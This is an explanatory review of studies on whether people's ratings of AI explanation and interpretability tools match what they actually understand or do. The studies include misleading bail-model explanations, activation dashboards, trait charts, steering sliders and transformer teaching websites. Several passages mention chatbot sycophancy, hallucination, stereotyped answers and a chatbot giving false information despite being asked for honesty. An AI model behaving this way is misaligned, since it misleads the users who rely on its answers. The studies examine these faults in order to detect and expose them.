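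In a later experiment, satisfaction and accuracy at first appear to agree. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, had 207 people learn to predict a model's judgements about income. Each explanation described what would have changed the judgement, such as that Mary would have earned over $50,000 if she had worked longer hours. One group saw a different target for each person, such as 62 hours for Mary and 45 for Joe. A second saw the same target for similar people, such as 50 hours for both. A third saw the shared targets and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

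Warren and colleagues report that accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and trust all tended to rise from the first group to the third, but average accuracy and satisfaction did not rise steadily across the groups. The second group, which had shared targets and no hint, had the highest accuracy (83.9%) and the lowest satisfaction (25.8 out of 40 on the scale by Hoffman and colleagues). The third group, which had the hint, was slightly less accurate (83.2%) and the most satisfied (28.5). The first group had the lowest accuracy (81.6%) and the second-highest satisfaction (26.6). The more accurate group was also the more satisfied in only one of the three pairwise comparisons, between the first group and the third.

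This is not strong evidence against ratings. The three groups did not differ significantly on accuracy or satisfaction. The paper reports the same test result for satisfaction as for confidence, apparently a copying error, but the averages imply a p-value of about 0.06 for satisfaction. People were right about 80% of the time from the start, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. Still, the largest difference in satisfaction was between two groups whose explanations differed only by one added remark.

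### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also be substantial but misrepresent the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built such explanations on purpose. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use prior jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and failures to appear.

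Next they wrote simple sets of rules that imitated the model's predictions without mentioning race or gender. This is possible because race and gender are correlated with other facts about people. If two inputs always have the same value, a model that uses one and an explanation that names the other will agree on every case. Researchers often judge an explanation by this agreement, called fidelity, but an explanation can have perfect fidelity while naming the wrong input.

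In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, with a warning that the explanations were only correlational. They then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
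| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The students were asked whether they trusted the model, not how satisfied they were with the explanations. The study still matters for ratings because a team that judged explanations by how much trust they inspired would have picked the most misleading one and rejected the one that revealed the problem.

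The students reacted sensibly to what they read, and nothing in the false explanation showed that it was false. To find that out, they would have needed some way to compare it with the model. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students query the model's behaviour through a range of explanations, only one trusted the model. Users can rate whether an explanation is clear, relevant and reassuring, but they can't rate its truth without other evidence about the model.

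*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) points out that an explanation of a wrong output may mislead users even when engineers have tried to make it accurate, especially if users find it hard to judge whether the output is right. Plausible falsehoods may be less persuasive to users who have their own views. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People tended to favour their own intuitions, and those who saw the explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

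### Why people feel that they understand

Part of the problem is what psychologists call an illusion of understanding, which *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines as a difference between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. That paper, on explainer videos, lists several possible causes and says that it's not yet clear how they work. Of these, AI researchers most often discuss the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand how everyday devices work, but rate their understanding lower once they're asked to explain one.

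Two of the proposed causes seem especially relevant to interpretability tools. People who can name a system's parts tend to think they know how the parts work together. A user who knows that the rows of an activation grid are layers and the columns are words may feel she understands the model, even though she has only learned what the axes mean. People also find it hard to picture what a complete explanation would look like, so they don't notice what is missing.

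*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for the illusion. Participants saw a table of loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a particular prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In one case, having three or more dependents lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. The table used red and blue shading to show these effects. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 worked online alone.

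| Stage | Supervised | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations raised self-rated understanding among the people working alone, but their ratings later fell. Taking the test made no significant difference to ratings in either group, although Rong and colleagues attribute the fall to people having to apply their understanding. Learning the test results did make a significant difference, and 72 of the 107 people working alone then lowered their ratings. They ended up rating their understanding of the model lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the supervised group,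 whose members spent longer on it.

Participants answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly when supervised and 2.66 when alone, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so they had learned a little. It's less certain that their earlier ratings were too high. Chromik and colleagues had told them that a 4 meant understanding which inputs matter more than others, and a person could know that and still get most of the predictions wrong. People might also feel less sure of themselves after hearing that they got three out of eight right. No group took the test without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

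A lower rating can even be a sign of learning. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, but said in conversation that it had improved. They said the explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they had begun to judge themselves by a higher standard. A tool that reveals how complicated a model is may therefore help its users without raising their ratings.

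In both the loan and pension studies, people's opinions either changed or correlated with their performance once they knew their scores. This suggests that users can judge more accurately how well a tool helped them if they get feedback first. But feedback requires a task with known answers, and a team that has one can use the scores directly.

Length may also make explanations seem better than they are. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with chatbots in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident in an answer even though the extra length did not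 improve accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in answers, not satisfaction, and the models they used are now old. Their result also seems to conflict with the finding by Lage and colleagues that people rate longer explanations as harder to use. The two findings are compatible if the effect of length depends on the reader's task. Someone who has to work through an explanation to answer a question has more work with every extra line, but someone who is only deciding whether to believe an answer can take the length as a sign that there are good reasons for it, without reading closely. Part of this problem can be fixed, because according to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, models can give explanations that let people gauge how uncertain an answer is, and so tell right answers from wrong ones more easily.

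Length could have contributed to the result with pensions as well. Shymanski and colleagues print three pairs of messages, and in two of them the placebic message is longer. They didn't set out to test the effect of length, so this is only a possibility. But a test of whether ratings respond to content has to keep the amount of material the same in both versions. That would be easy with an activation grid, because the team could shuffle the cells, give some colleagues the shuffled grid without telling them, and see whether they like it any less.

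## Displays of a chatbot's internal state: ratings compared with behaviour

In most of these experiments, people wrote the explanations by hand or software derived them from a model's inputs and outputs. Since 2024, a few research groups have built displays that read a chatbot's activations while people use it. They have recorded what users say about the displays and, in some cases, what users do with them. These few studies are mostly small, but their displays resemble an activation grid much more closely than coloured words do.

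### A dashboard of what a chatbot infers about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which shows a chatbot's guesses about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, doesn't normally state these guesses, so the researchers read them from its activations with simple classifiers called linear probes. To train the probes, they had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users who had specified characteristics. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained a probe to predict the right answer from the activations at that point. The best probes were right at least 94% of the time on conversations held back from training.

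Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with controls for overriding the guesses for the third. They rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary window. These results are all self-reported, as are the study's findings on trust and sense of control.

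The researchers mainly measured the chatbot's accuracy. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education matched what users said about themselves 78% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the dashboard helped anyone, or even whether it read the model correctly. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman. The dashboard had apparently displayed the chatbot's wrong guess correctly, so counting this case as an error penalises it for revealing the kind of fault it was built to reveal.

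Nearly half of users noticed biased answers. One man, for example, asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after he set his socioeconomic status to low. But the study had no known set of biases to find and no comparable count from the ordinary chat window, so we can't say how much the dashboard improved detection. Participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right, but they often trusted it less after they found stereotypes. Law students similarly tended to distrust a bail model when they could see that it used race and gender.

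### From activations to trait scores

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display of a chatbot's character for people who design chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Someone who asks for a "supportive" companion may get one that never disagrees with her, and the display is meant to show her this before she starts chatting.

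The tool covers eight traits of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Five are traits a designer might want, such as empathy and humour. The other three are safety risks: toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations and then measured how far a new prompt points that way:

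1. A second model wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job.
2. Llama responded to every situation under every prompt, which produced 400 replies, and the researchers stored its activations. A third model rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't fit their prompt.
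3. They averaged the activations within each reply, then across all the empathetic replies and across all the unempathetic ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a list of numbers, b, which stands for the direction of empathy.
4. When a user submits a system prompt, the tool takes the activations a at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word, or a punctuation mark) and computes

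score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If b = (3, 4), its length is 5. A prompt with a = (2, 1) then scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, which points towards empathy, and a prompt with a = (−1, −3) scores −3, which points away from it.

The researchers rescaled the scores using the most extreme values they could get from prompts written to produce extreme scores. If the highest empathy score was 5, our first prompt would get 2 / 5 = 0.4, and the user would see "empathetic" at 40% on a round chart with a wedge for each trait.

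To check the scores, the researchers had a model write prompts meant to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5. R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended levels account for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. The chart was therefore much less dependable on two of the three safety traits. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose which layer of the model to read. The check also compares the scores with what a prompt was meant to express, not with what the chatbot then did, and a chatbot can make things up even if its prompt demands the truth.

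### High ratings and unchanged behaviour

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people online to design a chatbot that gives emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, and rated their trust in it. Then 42 saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite their prompt at any time.

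| Measure | With the chart | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the chart (1 to 7) | 5.98 | not asked | |
| Wish to see it again (1 to 7) | 6.05 | not asked | |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | 0.45 |
| Got the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | 0.32 |
| Trust after chatting (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.042 |

The finished chatbots also had similar trait scores in both groups, and the groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

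The two high ratings are hard to judge because participants had no other display to compare the chart with, and people in the study by Silva and colleagues gave fairly favourable ratings even to explanations they had never seen.

The evidence on behaviour is also limited. The count of prompts appears to include the first one, so participants made less than one revision on average. The printed figures are compatible with anything from 0.4 fewer prompts per person with the chart to 0.5 more, an increase of about a third, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

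There is no right number of revisions, since a designer whose chart matches what she intended has no reason to change her prompt. Similar average traits don't show whether the tool helped, because designers may have wanted different things, and some could have come closer to their own goal without moving the average. The only evidence on this is their own ratings of whether they got the character they wanted, which didn't differ significantly. Participants liked a tool that had no visible benefit, which is a weaker finding than liking one that made them do worse.

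Karny and colleagues report that people misjudged how strongly 11 of 15 traits would appear. For example, they expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the tool's scores indicated. But participants made these predictions only once, before they saw the chart, so the study did not test whether the chart improved their predictions. After the chat, participants reported only how well they thought they could predict the traits.

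The study compared people's predictions with the tool's own scores, so some of the errors attributed to people may be the tool's, especially for sycophancy and hallucination. People's answers and the tool's scores were also on different scales, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting one into the other may have made the predictions look too extreme. For empathy, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.68, so people had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of it.

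Karny and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chart didn't change behaviour. The task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot. One session may have been too short to learn how to use the chart, and participants in both groups complained about the ten-minute limit. The researchers also propose features that force users to think about the chart, although such designs made systems less popular in the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos.

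All of this is plausible, and a harder task would be a good test. But if the task was too easy to need the chart, people rated the chart as very helpful when it had little chance to help them. A helpfulness rating from such a trial is weak evidence of whether the chart would be useful when a prompt goes wrong. One participant's comment suggests that it might be useful then. The participant had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave honesty low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

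### Trust without a change in behaviour

The change in trust from start to finish did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the chart (p = 0.44), although according to the paper's abstract the chart significantly increased trust. The group with the chart reported more trust after chatting, but it had also reported slightly more before anyone saw the chart. The gap, calculated from the printed statistics, was about 0.3 standard deviations at the start and 0.46 at the end.

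The result was also the only significant one among the seven questionnaire comparisons that the researchers made after people had seen the chart. If the chart had no effect, seven independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time. These tests overlap, so the exact chance is different, but a single p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence.

If the increase in trust is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Karny and colleagues argue that people trusted the system because they could see how their prompt affected it, without becoming overconfident about predicting it, and that this supports informed consent. But the chart may instead have reassured people because it looked professional, even though they had learned nothing that would help them notice a problem. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to include some chatbots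 that deserve distrust and see whether the chart lowers trust in them.

Trust can also fall without a clear change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answers to evidence in scholarly papers, rather than displaying the model's internal state. People trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), as its designers had hoped, but relied on its answers about as much (p = 0.31). Several participants had little time to edit, which may partly explain this. Someone who read only the trust scores would conclude that the interface had made people more careful.

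### A second trial that tested people after they saw the chart

The same team's next study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), filled the largest gap in the first by having 246 people judge a chatbot's behaviour after using the chart. It used a larger model and six traits, and this time R² was at least 0.90 for every trait.

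Each person chatted with two ready-made chatbots, a helpful assistant and a bolder character willing to play roles. Nobody saw a chart with the first. With the second, 81 people again had no chart, and 85 had a static chart computed from the system prompt alone. The other 80 had a dynamic chart that updated after every message, along with a history of each trait and alerts that marked the largest change. After ten minutes, participants rated how the chatbot had behaved. The researchers compared these ratings with the tool's average scores over the conversation:

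error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

People with either chart had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people with none (p = 0.008). Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the dynamic chart than with the static one (p = 0.037).

Usability ratings did not follow this order. On a standard questionnaire, the two charts scored about the same for practical qualities. Users found the static chart clearer and the dynamic one more innovative. A team choosing by clarity would have picked the static chart, which left users with larger errors. However, users of the dynamic chart reported checking it more often and relying on it more for their judgements, so the answers about use favoured the better chart.

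Confidence was misleading too, because people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, and trusted it more, although their errors were the largest. Karny and colleagues found no such increase among people with a chart and conclude that the charts restrain overconfidence. That may be right, but the increase in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046), and finding a significant rise in one group but not in the others is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly. The trust result is the reverse of the first study's, which is another reason not to rely on the first study.

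The improvement in accuracy is also questionable, because Karny and colleagues marked people's answers against the same quantity that the chart displays. They reply that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, since they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. But someone who roughly remembers the chart will still come closer to its average than someone who never saw it. People with a chart agreed with it more, but it's less clear that they understood the chatbot better.

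One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator, chose to judge it by reading its replies, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The tool's empathy score was negative on every turn, so the participant's error was among the largest in the group. Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use the chart, though they acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. The tool may have detected a coldness that was not apparent in the text, or its score may have been wrong.

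One reason to doubt the scores is that messages written to draw sycophancy out of the assistant moved its sycophancy score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for messages meant to bring out empathy. Three people checked a sample of the prompts used to validate the scores, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale, but this check too covered prompts rather than conversations. Independent readers could rate the conversations without seeing the chart, and the researchers could then test whose judgements came closer to the readers'.

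### Sliders that change the model

Some interfaces let users change a model's internal state as well as see it. In activation steering, the software adds a multiple of a direction like b to the activations while the model generates text, and users can set the multiple with a slider. User satisfaction should be most informative for these tools, because their purpose is to give users the text they want.

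*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) compared three steering designs with prompting alone. Fourteen people used all four for tasks such as choosing gifts and restaurants. One design had a slider, another had users choose between pairs of sample answers before the conversation, and the third adjusted itself to their reactions. Participants had already rated their preferences, for example on a scale from budget to luxury. The researchers measured how far each answer leaned towards either end of a scale by its similarity to two sets of Yelp reviews, such as reviews of cheap and expensive places.

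| Design | Correlation between answers and users' preferences | People who said they were likeliest to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between pairs | 0.59 | 3 |
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Adjusts itself | 0.26 | 5 |
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | 0 |

None of the steering designs differed significantly from prompting in satisfaction, likelihood of use or sense of control. Each participant's favourite was one of the steering designs, which is consistent with the measured match, but only three people preferred the design with the closest match.

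These results are weaker evidence against user ratings than they look. The p-values are too small for 14 data points, so Bo and colleagues must have counted many answers per person, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are. In the design with the closest match, the steering setting was almost uncorrelated with the answers (r = 0.04). One user whose setting was wrongly near "budget" had to keep asking for luxury gifts. What people typed may therefore explain some of the match. Similarity to Yelp reviews is also a crude measure of the quality of a gift suggestion, and the person buying the gift is probably a better judge.

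Ratings and behaviour agreed more closely in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026). The software has a model write 30 versions of a text, finds up to three directions in which the activations vary most, and has another model name them, for example "formality" or "urgency". Sixteen people revised drafts with sliders for these directions and also by prompting alone. The median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with prompting alone, and the average time per task was 3.22 minutes compared with 5.72. All sixteen were faster with the sliders, but only 11 preferred them overall, a majority that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

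The ratings agree with speed, as they did in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. People stopped when they were satisfied with the draft, so they may have finished sooner because the sliders worked well or because they settled for less. They rated their own success equally high with both interfaces, but Mallavarapu and Gu report no independent score for the finished texts. Participants were also unsure whether each slider changed only what its label described. A writer could use a slider to make a message more urgent, finish quickly and be satisfied without noticing that the slider had also made the message ruder.

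## Tools for learning how language models work: felt and tested understanding

People also use displays of model internals to learn how language models work. Such a tool is good if they understand models better afterwards, since they have no other task, such as revising a draft or finding a fault. A quiz measures this fairly directly. Self-ratings of understanding should also be most useful here, because they concern the same thing as the quiz. Some developers rely on general reactions instead. *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which presents an animated teaching tool for school and university classes, reports "generally positive" feedback from outreach events.

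### A website, a blog post and a video

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that shows in a diagram how a sentence passes through GPT-2, a small, old language model. Users can type their own text, open a component to see its calculations, and change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is.

In an experiment published in 2026, 90 people who knew little about generative AI each studied the website, a well-known blog post, or a popular video series for up to 45 minutes. They took a closed-book quiz of seven questions and rated their understanding of the same topics from 1 to 5. They also rated the learning experience, including how useful, enjoyable, and easy to follow the material was.

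| Measure | Website compared with blog post | Website compared with video |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.006) | About the same |
| Learning experience | Better (p = 0.026) | Better (p = 0.033) |

Cho and colleagues present the quiz and the ratings as converging evidence, but self-rated understanding agreed with the quiz only when the website was compared with the blog post. People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as high as the website's users did, yet scored about as low on the quiz as the blog's readers. Self-rated understanding alone would therefore have given no reason to choose the website over the videos.

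Cho and colleagues suspect an illusion of understanding, because a smooth narrative can feel clear without teaching viewers much. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but admitted forgetting the details by the time of the quiz. Because the quiz was closed-book, this comment also fits the simpler explanation that some viewers understood the videos and then forgot them.

Ratings of the learning experience were a better guide, since they favoured the website over both alternatives. In this study, asking people whether the material was useful and enjoyable would have led a team to a better choice than asking whether they understood it. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the website. Two-sided tests would double them, to about 0.04 for the quiz but to between 0.05 and 0.07 for the learning experience.

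Cho and colleagues also dropped 38 of the 128 participants, some for failing simple questions about the material they had studied. Each group got different questions, so the check may have removed more inattentive people from one group than from another.

Ratings and scores were both low on one topic, the multilayer perceptron, which is a component found in every layer of the model. It was also the only topic for which the website had no interactive features. Ratings like these could help a designer decide which part of a lesson to improve.

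### Reading a model's state as words

Someone can know a model's components without knowing how it arrived at a particular word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where people with no training in AI can investigate this themselves. The site offers two techniques that researchers use to study model internals and runs them on large open models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

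One technique is the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state into words. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token of the prompt. After the last layer, it compares that list with a fixed table that has a row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score, or logit:

score of a token = state · that token's row

The logit lens does the same calculation with states from earlier layers, as if they were the final ones. Real states have thousands of entries, but suppose one has only two, (2, 1), and the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Paris scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and Rome scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If these were the only tokens, Paris would have a probability of e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵) ≈ 0.88.

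PatchLens shows the results as an activation grid. Each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell contains the top-scoring token. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 contains "France", and clicking it shows "Paris" in third place.

So the model's state at that point contains information about France, but the model might not use it. The other technique, activation patching, tests this by moving a state from one run of the model into another:

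1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and keep its internal states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the state at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the stored state at "Tower". The model now answers "Paris".

On PatchLens, users do this by dragging a cell from one grid onto the other. The result shows that the moved state carries enough information to change the answer from Rome to Paris. It doesn't show that the information is stored only there, or that layer 20 would matter for another pair of landmarks. Researchers try many layers, positions and prompts before drawing such conclusions.

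### PatchLens compared with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to a tool. The analysis covers 61 of them, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. After exploring their tool, participants rated the experience, took a quiz of 13 multiple-choice questions on nine topics, and then rated how well they could explain each topic.

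| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score (out of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Mental demand, median (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 | p = 0.009 |
| Correlation between self-rating and quiz score | 0.44 | 0.52 | |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | |

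Among users of the same tool, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher. But on average, PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than users of the other tool did, and scored lower. The invented tools A and B showed the same pattern.

However, the quiz result is inconclusive. The interval runs from an advantage of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to an advantage of 0.34 for PatchLens, and the difference in self-ratings is even less certain. Ratings and performance may have diverged, but the study doesn't show that they did.

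It was too small to settle the matter. With 61 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.20 questions, or 17 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from an hour with a website. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference of 1.22 questions equally reliably would take about

61 × (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 200 people.

The estimate also depends on who is in the sample. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, four of them because they had changed their answers about their AI background until they qualified for the study. That is a good reason, but including all six more than halves the gap, to 0.54 questions. The people who used Transformer Explainer were also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but this doesn't seem to explain their higher scores, because the gap is 1.28 questions after a statistical adjustment for this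 and another initial difference.

The tools' ratings clearly differed only on mental demand, which was lower for PatchLens. It's unclear whether this is an advantage. PatchLens may explain things in a less tiring way, but it also teaches fewer technical terms, so its users may have had less to take in. In written comments, 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of PatchLens users. More PatchLens users mentioned trouble with the controls (34% against 10%). These percentages are rough, because the two people who sorted the comments often disagreed before settling on a final version.

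Both tools scored below 68, the usual benchmark for software, on the System Usability Scale (SUS). Transformer Explainer did so even though it had compared well with a blog post and a video, which different people had rated.

The two groups differed far more in how they used the tools than in what they said about them. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, while Transformer Explainer users ran 27, nearly all of which extended the example already on the screen. One PatchLens user typed that cats are made up of small mice, then left a sentence about dogs unfinished to see whether the model would continue the false pattern. The difference in behaviour between the groups is clearer than the one Karny and colleagues first found with their chart of a chatbot's character.

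PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests experiments to try, but activity isn't the same as learning. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) logged what people did in interactive articles about AI and found that most counts of activity had little relation to how much people improved.

Lincroft and colleagues also converted the five-point self-ratings to percentages and compared them with quiz scores. On average, PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, and Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 10.5 points below theirs. The conversion treats a rating of 3 as getting half the questions right, which participants had no reason to assume, so we can't conclude that one group was overconfident and the other too modest. The difference between the groups is more informative, but it has no reported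 margin of error and is subject to all the uncertainty of the quiz.

### Errors that come from the quiz

One of the 13 questions may have put PatchLens users at a disadvantage. In the question, someone gives a chatbot three labelled film reviews before asking it to classify a fourth, and participants had to choose what changes inside the model. The correct answer is that the examples become part of the model's input, while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Three of the four options mention weights, a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. A PatchLens user could understand that the examples are only input and still fail to recognise the right answer.

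Without this question, the gap between the tools falls by a quarter, from 1.22 questions to 0.91. The share of people who answered it correctly must therefore have differed by about 31 percentage points between the tools.

It isn't clear that the question should be dropped. Anyone who reads about AI elsewhere will soon come across the word "weights", so leaving it out of a tutorial is a real drawback. Lincroft and colleagues noticed the problem only when they later reviewed the questions. They kept this one in their main analysis and, as a check, also reported the result with it excluded. That seems right, because researchers who could drop inconvenient questions after the fact could choose their own result.

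The quiz's omissions matter more for judging PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues limited the quiz to topics that either tool could teach, such as which text a chatbot takes as input and why it can state falsehoods confidently. It had no questions about what a patching result does and doesn't establish. This made the quiz fair to both tools, but someone could have learned to use patching well without scoring any higher. A team that wants to train people to find faults in models would need to test how well they use patching.

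People rated themselves right after the quiz, when they had just discovered which topics they struggled with. The correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 may therefore overstate how closely self-ratings would follow knowledge in a trial without a quiz, where a team would most need them. The effect could be small, since people in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues hardly changed their self-ratings after a test until they saw their results.

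Fifteen of the 61 people gave all nine topics the same rating. Identical ratings raise Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.95 here, but they can't show which topics a person understands. Lincroft and colleagues could not establish whether the other 46 rated themselves higher on the topics they got right. Self-ratings may therefore identify the people who understood most without showing what any of them misunderstood.

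A fall in scores can be misleading too. Zhao and colleagues gave 605 people an interactive article about one of four AI topics, a PDF with the same content, or nothing. On language models, people who used the interactive article raised their ratings of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and people who read the PDF raised theirs by 0.15. Yet all three groups, including the one given nothing, showed some declines in test performance.

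People were more confident after the lessons but scored lower on the test. The lessons may not have made them less knowledgeable, because scores also fell among people who had no lesson, and the later test included additional questions that may have been harder. The test also had only a few questions. The ratings covered AI in general, with statements such as "I can operate AI applications in everyday life", while the test required people to spot risks in realistic cases and choose remedies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about than topics such as fairness. That may well be true, but harder questions would produce the same result.

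Even a good quiz doesn't measure what people do with their knowledge. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru in which a short lesson on how a chatbot works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore more of the correct ones. They also cite a study in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's responses. A team that wants people to use chatbots more wisely can't assume that raising their quiz scores will achieve this.

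### Complaints that led to repairs

Before their main study, Lincroft and colleagues used ratings and comments in a way that is much easier to defend. They gave an early version of PatchLens to ten philosophy graduate students for two hours. Nine filled in the SUS, with scores from 32.5 to 75 and an average of 51.9, well below the usual benchmark. The average suggested that something was wrong, and the students' comments showed what it was:

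| What students reported | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| They couldn't find their way around without outside help | Built a step-by-step walkthrough into the tool |
| The control for skipping layers was unclear | Added a short note that explains it |
| The orange colour marking the final prediction was unclear | Removed it |
| They forgot how the two techniques differed | Expanded the tutorial and linked explanations to each view |
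| A stray space at the end of a prompt gave misleading output | Fixed the bug |

None of these repairs requires evidence that SUS scores can rank tools. With the stray space, two students lost confidence in the tool, which led the researchers to a real error.

The average rose to 59.1 in the main study, but this doesn't show that the repairs worked, and Lincroft and colleagues don't claim that it does. The pilot took place in a workshop with an instructor, while the main study used people recruited online, and an average of nine scores is imprecise.

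Some students found the display crowded, but the researchers kept it dense so that users could see a prediction develop across all the layers. They also turned down a request to let users patch several places at once, since that would make results harder to interpret. Complaints about the layout returned in the main study. Comments can reveal the drawbacks of a crowded display, but deciding whether to accept them requires testing what people learn from a sparser one.

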